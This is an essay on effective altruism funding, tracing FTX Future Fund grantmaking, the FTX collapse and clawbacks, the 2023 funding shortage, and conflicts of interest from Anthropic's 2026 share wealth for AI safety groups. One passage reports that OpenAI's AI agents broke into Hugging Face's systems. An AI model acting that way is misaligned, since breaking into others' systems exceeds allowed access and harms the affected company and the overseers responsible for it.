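Beckstead's staff told almost no rejected applicants why they had been turned down. He said that writing to more than 1,600 people would take time from all their other work, and that angry applicants might post badly worded replies on Twitter or threaten to sue. A commenter who had worked at the recruitment company Triplebyte thought this fear was exaggerated. Triplebyte had sent feedback to every candidate by assembling emails from prewritten paragraphs. Brief reasons would also have let applicants point out factual mistakes that the fund was otherwise unlikely to discover.

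By June, the fund was most excited about regranting, because it had found projects the staff wouldn't have known about and took less than half as much of their time per dollar as the open call. The open call had brought in few founders from outside the movement. One commenter thought this was weak evidence about whether such founders existed, because the three-week application window was too short for people with full-time jobs to invent a project. Another suggested waiting a few years, then comparing projects that had narrowly won funding with those that had narrowly missed it. The two groups would have started out much alike, so a difference in their results would show what the grants had achieved.

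The fund planned a systematic review of regranting once the trial ended in October. FTX collapsed the next month, and all five staff members resigned, as Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues announced in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*.

### Trevor Klee's criticism

At the end of September 2022, Trevor Klee, an entrepreneur developing a drug for autoimmune disease in cats, asked the FTX Future Fund to cut its giving drastically until it knew how to spend wisely. His *The FTX Future Fund needs to slow its charitable spending way down* (2022) singles out two of the fund's projects. One was a prize of up to $500,000 for changing the fund's mind about the risk from AI. The other was a regranting programme run by Clearer Thinking, with up to $500,000 for projects that would "significantly improve the future". People could win up to $13,000 by betting on which projects Clearer Thinking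 would choose, or by giving the judges helpful information.

Klee thought this kind of spending was turning effective altruism into a movement that people joined for the money. He asked why a young member would work for $40,000 negotiating the price of mosquito nets if an essay could earn $500,000.

The prize is easier to defend than Klee allowed. The fund had already put about $20 million into AI. If an essay persuaded it to move $10 million to something 20% better, the gain would be worth $2 million, four times the largest prize. This doesn't address Klee's worry about careers, but one of his critics thought that few people would become full-time essayists and that paid community building was a bigger temptation.

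That critic, who helped run the betting and had invested in Klee's company, also defended the Clearer Thinking programme. The critic argued that the proposals looked odd because the applicants had agreed to publish them, whereas most funders keep proposals private. Applicants usually ask for more than they expect to get, the critic added, and the form had also asked what they could do with $30,000. The critic said the applicants' long answers to objections suggested that they cared about their projects. Klee replied that they had to answer objections if they wanted the money. The programme's organisers complained that Klee had misdescribed several projects and hinted that some applicants were grifters without taking the time to understand their plans.

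Klee was also judging proposals before Clearer Thinking had chosen among them. Weak finalists might mean that the programme attracted poor ideas, but they couldn't show that it would fund those ideas. His article is therefore better evidence about who was applying than about any grantmaker's standards.

Klee made his best point in the replies, when his critic said that a funder who never backs bad-looking projects is far too cautious. He distinguished moonshots from grifts. If a funder backs 1,000 ambitious projects, many will fail, and that is fine. If one fails because somebody like Bernie Madoff was in charge of the money, the funder has made a mistake. This distinction usefully separates a low bar from bad checking, although no sensible funder would try to prevent every theft. Investigating 1,000 grants at $1,000 each would cost $1 million, which is a lot to spend to stop one person stealing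 $50,000. It is worthwhile only if fraud is more common than that, or if a scandal would cost the funder much more than the stolen money.

### What became of the 2022 grants

Some AI safety grants from 2022 seem to have gone well. That June, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors. The programme had seven mentors at the time and 15 by the following year, and it had far more good applicants than places. Bergal and colleagues reported that the vast majority of participants were positive about it and that many later received grants from the same fund. Those later grants show that the fund was still happy with its choice, but they aren't independent evidence that the choice was good.

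The fund also paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. Smith's team published a method for finding interpretable patterns inside language models, and Anthropic later published similar work. Zhang considered this research, including Anthropic's, some of the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023. A senior researcher who read a draft strongly disagreed, arguing that Anthropic's results were much more valuable and that the independent work hadn't settled enough for others to build on. Zhang admitted lacking the expertise to judge. If specialists can't agree on the value of a finished paper, a grantmaker reading the proposal two years earlier had little hope of predicting it exactly.

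In early 2022 Zhang recommended a $200,000 grant for three engineers to build Manifold, the betting site later used for the Clearer Thinking contest. By June 2023 he still thought the team was strong and was broadly glad to have funded it, but he was less sure that the grant had been worth it, partly because $200,000 had become much harder to replace.

The Future Fund's most visible disappointment was the Atlas Fellowship, which the fund named in June 2022 as a clear example of the massively scalable projects it wanted. Atlas closed the next year, partly for lack of funding, so its failure reflects the fund's forecast of how much money would be available as much as its assessment of Atlas.

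The funders picked most of these examples, and Zhang and colleagues warned that the grants they highlighted were probably unrepresentative. In 2023 a reader asked how many of the people paid to learn AI safety skills were doing useful work several years later. A fund manager had no public figures to offer but thought people often moved into useful work quickly, and said the fund was trying to arrange outside evaluations. The same manager guessed that evaluators wrote out an estimate of costs and benefits for only 5% to 20% of grants. When others asked for an assurance that the fund wouldn't support work that did more harm than good, several managers said they couldn't give a strong one.

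### Why grantmakers seldom find out

Bad charities often survive when a bad company would close, as MacAskill had acknowledged. JamesÖz (2026), a funder whose grants go partly to helping animals, quotes Kevin Starr of the Mulago Foundation in *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, published that March. Starr observed that funders like himself never lose their jobs for achieving too little. Funders who make poor grants can therefore keep making them.

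JamesÖz noticed that people began to agree with him more, and to laugh at his jokes, almost as soon as he had money to give. He usually heard about an organisation's problems from somebody other than the organisation itself. Applicants would defend a plan by saying that even a 1% chance of success made it worthwhile, when the real chance might be 0.01%. If success would be worth $100 million, a 1% chance is worth $1 million and a 0.01% chance only $10,000, so this mistake matters a great deal to a funder who relies on rare successes.

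He suspects that many organisations say their work can't be measured to excuse themselves from trying. He argues that even when the benefits are decades away, a funder can check for progress towards them. In AI safety, a funder could find out whether trainees are still doing research after two years and whether other researchers use their results. It would still have to guess whether the research had made a catastrophe less likely, but it would notice the projects that had stopped producing anything.

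To guard against overpromising, JamesÖz cuts almost every applicant's stated goals by at least half. This is reasonable for one funder, but it penalises honesty if applicants come to expect it. An organisation that promises 10 results and delivers 10 gets credit for 5, while one that promises 20 and delivers 10 gets credit for all 10. He tries to offset this by placing more trust in organisations that volunteer bad news.

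## Was the problem the amount of money or its source?

Members of the effective altruism community spent the spring of 2022 worrying that applicants would deceive donors. Grantmakers at least tried to check applicants, but few people asked questions about the donors. That November, FTX customers tried to withdraw their deposits and found that the exchange couldn't pay, because Bankman-Fried, one of those donors, had taken billions of dollars of their money. His fraud was much bigger than any a grantee could have committed. Beckstead and colleagues resigned from the Future Fund on 10 November.

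If the amount of money caused the problems of spring 2022, complaints should have faded when funding ran short and returned with the next fortune, even if it was made honestly. If the source was to blame, money made honestly should have led to fewer complaints. Effective altruists have since been through a funding shortage and the start of another boom, which gives some basis for comparison.

### The question about where the money came from

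Commenting in December 2025 on jenn's *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, Nathan Young thought MacAskill's essay on the funding situation had left out two questions: whether the money had been acquired ethically, and how much the movement would be harmed if it hadn't. People did doubt FTX's value in 2022, as keith_wynroe did when Coinbase's shares fell, but the popular posts that spring were about how people spent the money and who was chasing it.

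Asking where the money came from might not have exposed the fraud, since professional investors who had bought shares in FTX missed it too. It could still have led some groups to rely on FTX less. Young also explained why people don't ask. He had talked to Bankman-Fried, and even after the crash he was reluctant to insult him in case Bankman-Fried became powerful again. The amount and the source are therefore hard to separate, because people are less willing to ask about the source of money when the donor might give more.

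abrahamrowe had a similar experience. About six months before the collapse he drafted a Forum post on his concerns about Carrick Flynn's campaign, which Bankman-Fried was paying for, and never published it. He later regretted this. His draft was about reputation and values, though, and he hadn't suspected fraud either.

### Unpaid grants and repayments

The Future Fund's staff wrote that they were "devastated" that the fund would probably be unable to pay many promised grants, Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported. Some grantees had already hired people or turned down other work. Those who had received their money could face a clawback, in which the lawyers running a bankrupt company's estate demand back money the company gave away before it failed, so that they can repay its creditors.

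Suppose a group spends $100,000 a month and has $1 million in the bank, $400,000 of it from FTX. If the group sets aside the FTX money until it knows whether it must return it, it can keep going for six months instead of ten. It has to start raising money four months earlier, at the same time as everyone else who lost a grant.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had spent little of its FTX grant and had other supporters willing to fill the gap. ARC promised in *Funding from FTX* to set the money aside, and by 2024 it had returned the grant to FTX's estate, less legal and administrative costs. ARC thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money, especially on projects they would never have started without FTX. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX money in a settlement.

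Effective Ventures' American arm agreed to repay $22.5 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to a court filing that Oliver Habryka posted in *Habryka's quick takes*. Most of the money had gone to CEA and Longview Philanthropy. The American arm said it had already found the funds for the repayment and that none of its projects would have to contribute. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy was paying. If he was right, money from Moskovitz and Tuna that could have funded new work went to repay Bankman-Fried's creditors.

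Habryka's own organisation, Lightcone, had received about $4 million and spent almost all of it by the time FTX failed. Lightcone offered FTX's estate a large part of its remaining assets, but the estate refused without making a counter-offer. Lightcone eventually settled with help from Jaan Tallinn, according to a Lightcone statement that CinnasVerses, a hostile critic, quoted online.

Individual grantees also had to decide what to do with money from FTX. *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* is about the $6,000 its author had not spent from an FTX grant. The author concluded that people can't earn stolen money after the fact by doing the work it was meant to fund, and that the money should go to the victims through the estate, or else to charity.

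The FTX estate's deadline for suing grantees passed in November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. This ended two years of uncertainty for most grantees, but those the estate had already sued, or who had agreed to extend the deadline, could still be liable.

Any large donor who goes broke can leave pledges unpaid, but the fraud made demands for repayment much more likely. In a comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, Young suggested that things could have gone differently if the movement had saved much of FTX's money, as patient philanthropists advise. Another commenter replied that unspent money was the easiest for the estate to recover. Saving would therefore have helped only if FTX had obtained the money honestly.

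Each group's losses also depended on how much it relied on FTX. A group that gets 60% of its budget from one donor loses most of its staff if that donor fails. A group with ten unrelated donors who each give 10% can probably survive losing any one of them. A smaller budget wouldn't have protected the first group, nor would a more honest donor who lost a fortune.

### The shortage of 2023

In July 2023, *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reported that AI alignment funding had gone from surplus to shortage within a month or two. Its author wasn't a grantmaker and relied mostly on word of mouth. A recent grant round called Lightspeed had attracted far more promising applications than it could fund, and the Long-Term Future Fund had run short of money, which its managers confirmed in the comments.

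One commenter thought the earlier abundance had helped cause the shortage. FTX's money, and the promise of more, had brought new people and projects into AI safety. When FTX failed, those people all applied to the remaining funders. On this account, the expectation of money did lasting damage even where FTX had paid nothing.

The shortage was uneven. A commenter calculated that in 2022 Open Philanthropy made 53 AI safety grants averaging about $1.3 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund made 135 averaging $38,000. Open Philanthropy staff had told another commenter that they lacked grantmakers, not money. Someone else took Open Philanthropy's higher funding bar as a sign that money was short too. Both could be true, and an established organisation might still get $1 million from a funder that had no time to read a request for $10,000.

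Grantees began to look for savings. An employee of FAR, an AI safety organisation, admitted that FAR kept money in accounts paying no interest when it could have earned about 5%. On $2 million, that is $100,000 a year, enough to pay a junior researcher. The employee also suggested haggling over rent and computing power, and having fewer private offices. The lost interest is weak evidence that abundant funding had made people careless, because American interest rates were close to zero until early 2022 and there was little interest to collect during most of the boom.

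Another commenter argued that a very large sum would ruin alignment research even if it came from a government. If somebody put $100 billion into the field, people with useless projects that sounded relevant would soon make up more than 90% of it. They would then decide which work counted as successful and who got the next grants. The commenter thought cancer research had survived something like this because clinical trials eventually show which treatments work, while alignment researchers have no such test.

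This is the clearest argument that the amount matters by itself, since it doesn't depend on anyone being dishonest. One reply was that even a horribly inefficient system with that much money would achieve more than a few hundred dedicated hobbyists, and that alignment was still a smaller field than linguistics. Both sides could be right, but about different sums. The field might well be swamped by $100 billion, but it had far less in 2022, when Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants came to a little over $70 million.

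### Why Lightcone closed its offices

Lightcone opened its shared offices in Berkeley in August 2021, and perhaps 500 to 600 people used them. In January 2023 Habryka and his colleague Ben Pace told members that the offices would close on 24 March. Habryka had thought the offices were useful only if the people working on AI risk were roughly on track to solve the problem, and he no longer believed they were. His trust had been falling for a year, and the collapse of FTX had reduced it further. He and Pace didn't give a lack of money as the reason for closing.

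Pace complained that more people were coming to Berkeley for an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant colleagues, or because they had noticed that others were handing out money on trust. One person he interviewed often couldn't tell whether newcomers were curious about some research or trying to find out what funders rewarded, because they asked the same questions either way. Pace also had more ordinary complaints. Running two sites took too much time, the rent was about 1.5 times what it needed to be, and people in the offices had started few projects together.

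The best evidence is a list of worries that Habryka wrote in October 2022, before anyone knew about the fraud at FTX. He thought the extra money and status had made people more anxious about belonging to the inner circle. He had felt strong pressure to keep interesting but socially awkward people out of the offices, had given in, and thought this was probably a terrible mistake. These complaints can't have come from hindsight about FTX, so they support the view that the amount of money mattered. But they are one person's impressions, and Habryka suspected that he might just dislike seeing his social circle become more professional.

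Many of his other worries were about things that had little to do with grants and would have continued if everyone's funding had been halved. He feared that some alignment research was helping companies sell AI, which attracted more investment. He also wrote that influential people had asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors, including posts that said OpenAI didn't take alignment seriously. He thought they were protecting reputations.

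By January 2023, only about ten weeks had passed since FTX collapsed. The people who had moved to Berkeley for the money hadn't had time to leave, so we can't tell from that winter's complaints whether a longer funding shortage would have solved the problem.

### Showy spending after the money had gone

*The funding conversation we left unfinished* quotes an early 2024 essay in which the blogger Ozy Brennan was still complaining about showy spending. Brennan had long wanted effective altruist charities to pay better than most nonprofits, and accepted that a good investor might lose 99 bets to win one large success. But Brennan thought effective altruists should try to do as much good as possible with every dollar, and that some were drawn to travel, adventure and famous people because those things are glamorous, which is easy to confuse with saving the world because that is glamorous too.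 Brennan wrote that, whatever a yacht costs, other people may reasonably think that somebody whose idea of effective altruism involves yachts has "lost the plot".

If Brennan is right, a funding cut wouldn't solve the problem, because people can pursue glamour on a small budget. jenn took Brennan's essay as a sign that the troubles of 2022 had persisted. But a 2024 essay can describe things people did years earlier, and Brennan didn't count how often they happened.

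Other groups had very little money. Around the same time, AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme, was struggling to raise enough to continue. One former participant thought it cost about a fiftieth as much as its best-known rival. Several alumni credited it with getting them into the field, and one donor who gave €5,000 thought it insane that funders were letting it end. A sceptic put the chance that funders had a good reason not to fund it at more than 30%. When money is short, a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether the funder disliked the project or ran out of money.

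### Anthropic's promised money

Anthropic first sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity (reported by Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Associated Press). There are two other large sources of promised money, and Canelakes (2026) described the limits on each in *'Voluntary, revocable'* for Fortune. The table values all three at the $83 offer price.

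| Source | Approximate value | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The company owns it and hasn't said when it will pay out |
| Employees' pledged shares and the company's match | $66 billion | Many employees can't sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges | $112 billion | Not legally binding, and the founders may have to wait up to a year to sell |

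The total is about $248 billion, nearly all of it in the shares of one company, and charities have received very little so far. Effective altruists have been in this position before, but this time the company, Anthropic, sells a real product to real customers. In Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026), the biosecurity researcher Jeff Kaufman said that even if the whole AI industry collapsed, nobody could claw back donations that employees had made from honestly earned shares.

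A fall in the share price would still do a lot of damage. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expected midsize donors to matter more. Having many donors helps a charity if one of them loses interest, but much less if they all own the same shares. If a charity's 20 donors each held 90% of their wealth in Anthropic, a 60% fall in the price would make all of them 54% poorer at once.

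### Whether the money will reach the movement

jenn's post, written almost a year before the flotation, argued that the movement had never finished working out what plentiful money does to a community that runs on trust. jenn was more worried about who would leave and who would join than about whether charities could use the money. The expected donors were dozens or perhaps a few hundred software engineers, each able to give somewhere between the high hundreds of thousands and the low millions of dollars a year.

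A sceptic replied that the discussion was premature, because Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn had all managed their own giving and Bankman-Fried's impulsive generosity was the exception. A careful new billionaire would hire some staff or give directly to a few charities rather than hand a fortune to the movement's own funds. The sceptic gave a 50% chance to each of three things: that Anthropic would go public within two years, that its rich staff would then give heavily to the movement's own organisations, and that worrying in advance would help if they did. Together, these estimates gave about a one-in-eight chance that the discussion was worth having. The sceptic called the numbers arbitrary, but the first event has now happened, which raises the result to one in four.

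Austin Chen and the sceptic also disagreed about the total. Chen, who estimated that Anthropic's staff held about $21 billion in shares, expected something like ten new Open Philanthropies within two to six years. The sceptic assumed that people sympathetic to effective altruism owned half of those shares and would give half of their holdings to its causes, which comes to about $5 billion, or roughly one Open Philanthropy. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have now pledged about $23 billion in shares, more than Chen thought they owned, and that Anthropic would add about $53 billion. Both Chen and the sceptic had underestimated the money, though it is still unknown how much of it will go to effective altruist causes.

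Early signs are mixed on whether money from Anthropic and its employees will go to effective altruist causes. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. Coefficient Giving advertises funds for anyone giving over $250,000 a year, which would suit busy employees. But when Anthropic pledged $50 million to Bay Area charities, the first recipients included a food bank, a winter shelter and a firefighters' toy programme. Many employees may also give through donor-advised funds, which let them take as long as they like to make grants.

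The expectation alone has affected people. In May 2026 abrahamrowe wrote that over the previous two months he had again felt the way he did before FTX collapsed. He didn't think anyone was committing an enormous fraud this time, and he considered Anthropic's work far more important than FTX's. But people were offering him jobs that paid much more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world, and telling him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence by 10 to 1,000. Many people he knew were spending more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

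This testimony is useful because the same person felt the same way about two very different sources of money. One commenter, Mjreard, offered the kinder explanation that people disagreed with abrahamrowe about what does the most good. Denkenberger pointed out that probably thousands of well-qualified effective altruists still couldn't get a job in the movement, where each vacancy attracts something like 30 to 300 applicants. Well-connected people may be experiencing a boom that most members are not. JamesÖz, the funder who halves applicants' goals, had noticed more people "functionally cosplaying" an interest in effective altruism to get grants.

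Greg Colbourn thought abrahamrowe had judged the source of the new money far too generously. He considered Anthropic much worse than FTX because it was building technology that might kill everyone, and he no longer called himself an effective altruist because of the movement's support for it. People who think Anthropic makes AI safer will reject this view, but members still disagree about whether the new money comes from an acceptable source, even though nobody stole it.

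### Paying the people who check the company

Hardly any of FTX's grantees worked on cryptocurrency, so its donations didn't depend on what they said about it. But many AI safety groups study Anthropic and its competitors, so Anthropic employees who donated to them would be funding people who judge the company their wealth came from.

Donors who still work at an AI company, or hold much of their wealth in AI shares, have an obvious reason not to fund campaigns to pause AI development. A commenter under *The funding conversation we left unfinished* accepted that these donors can spend their money as they like, but feared that other people would change their behaviour to suit them. Writers might decide not to publish a post in favour of a pause. A grantmaker might stop recommending such campaigns even to clients with no AI shares, for fear of annoying the clients who have them. This worried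 the commenter more than a student faking an interest in effective altruism to get a free trip.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, from March 2026, compares groups funded by Anthropic's employees to an institute funded by the drug company whose drugs it tests. The drugs may be good and the researchers honest, but the institute would find it very hard to publish a result that ruined its funder. If thousands of Anthropic's employees each support the groups they find sensible, groups that help the company evaluate its models will grow, and those that want it to stop will stay small.

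The essay predicts that over the next five years, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than average. It is wrong if more than half the funding comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic. These predictions are better than most arguments on the subject because they can be checked, but the two funding tests overlap. If 45% of the money came from Anthropic shares and the rest from governments and unrelated foundations, both tests would be met. Groups that want a pause might also grow slowly because most donors, including those with no shares, think they are mistaken.

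Giving the shares away doesn't remove the conflict of interest. Suppose an employee pledges $10 million in shares and the company donates three more for each one, so that charities will get $40 million. A safety report that cuts the share price by 10% costs those charities $4 million. The employee loses no money personally but may still hope the report is wrong. One Anthropic employee wrote on LessWrong that holding shares didn't affect their decisions much. They had considered irrevocably committing all their shares to charity, mainly so that others could trust a colleague who was visibly unbiased. People are poor judges of their own bias, so the employee may be wrong about how little the shares affected them.

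The commenter under jenn's post proposed several remedies:

- Groups could publish how much of their money comes from people with large interests in AI companies.
- They could limit such money to a fixed share of their budget, and groups that advise on AI policy could refuse large gifts of this kind altogether.
- Funders could give sensitive groups several years' money in advance, or let somebody independent decide whether to end a grant.
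- Donors without AI shares could pay for more criticism of AI companies.

Disclosure is easy, but it only gives readers a reason to be suspicious. A limit does more, because a group with a $5 million budget that takes no more than 20% from AI insiders can offend all of them and lose at most $1 million. But it's difficult to raise the other $4 million from people who don't have the same interests. Moskovitz and Tuna were early investors in Anthropic. Pollard reports that they moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit personally, but the commenter pointed out that this may just have given the nonprofit a conflict of interest.

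### What safety groups have done so far

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It had also turned down other donations to protect its impartiality. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, accepts money from the large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policy on gifts from AI companies' employees. Transformer disclosed that it had an interest too, because its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

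Anthropic's revised safety policy of February 2026 requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Open Philanthropy and led work on the policy at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofit that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

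Despite METR's caution, Bass (2026) claimed in a hostile social media post in September 2026 that METR was on Anthropic's payroll through foundations that hold the company's shares. Nine months earlier, the commenter under jenn's post had predicted that critics would describe safety groups as something like a lobbying arm for Anthropic's shareholders. A group that refuses every direct gift can still face this charge if its other funders hold the shares.

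Stan (2026) makes a more careful version of the argument in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, to help investigate how OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stan argues that as more of this kind of funding comes from AI fortunes, independent scrutiny of AI companies will depend on their share prices. A crash could then reduce scrutiny just when it had made the companies desperate and more likely to cut corners.

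The best evidence against the fear that money would silence critics came on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The Center for AI Safety joined scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in signing a statement that accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself. The center titled its announcement *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*. At least one prominent safety nonprofit was therefore willing to offend a huge group of possible donors just as they were becoming rich, though we don't know how many others considered doing the same and decided against it.

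### The limits of comparing three periods

Neither the amount of money nor its source explains the problems of these years well on its own. Habryka had complaints before the fraud came out, and abrahamrowe felt the same unease about a company he considers legitimate, so dishonest money wasn't the whole problem. But the source mattered too, because even if FTX had been smaller, any group that relied on it would still have lost its grants and faced demands for repayment.

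The comparison can't show how much of the trouble came from the amount of money and how much from its source, because too much else changed at the same time. Between 2022 and 2026, AI safety went from an obscure field to a national political issue. Many of the people who came for FTX's money stayed through the shortage. Several of the accounts also come from the same few people, who remember 2022 and may be quick to see it happening again. The third period has hardly started, since most of Anthropic's shareholders can't give much away until 2027.

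That delay makes a better study possible. Somebody could record now what each safety group publishes about Anthropic, which donors it accepts and how much it spends on travel and events, then do so again after employees are free to give. If groups that took the money became less critical of Anthropic while METR and others that refused it didn't, the source would be the more likely cause. If all of them spent more lavishly as money spread through the field, the amount would be. The groups that refuse money were probably more careful to begin with, so the study would have to look at how each group changed.
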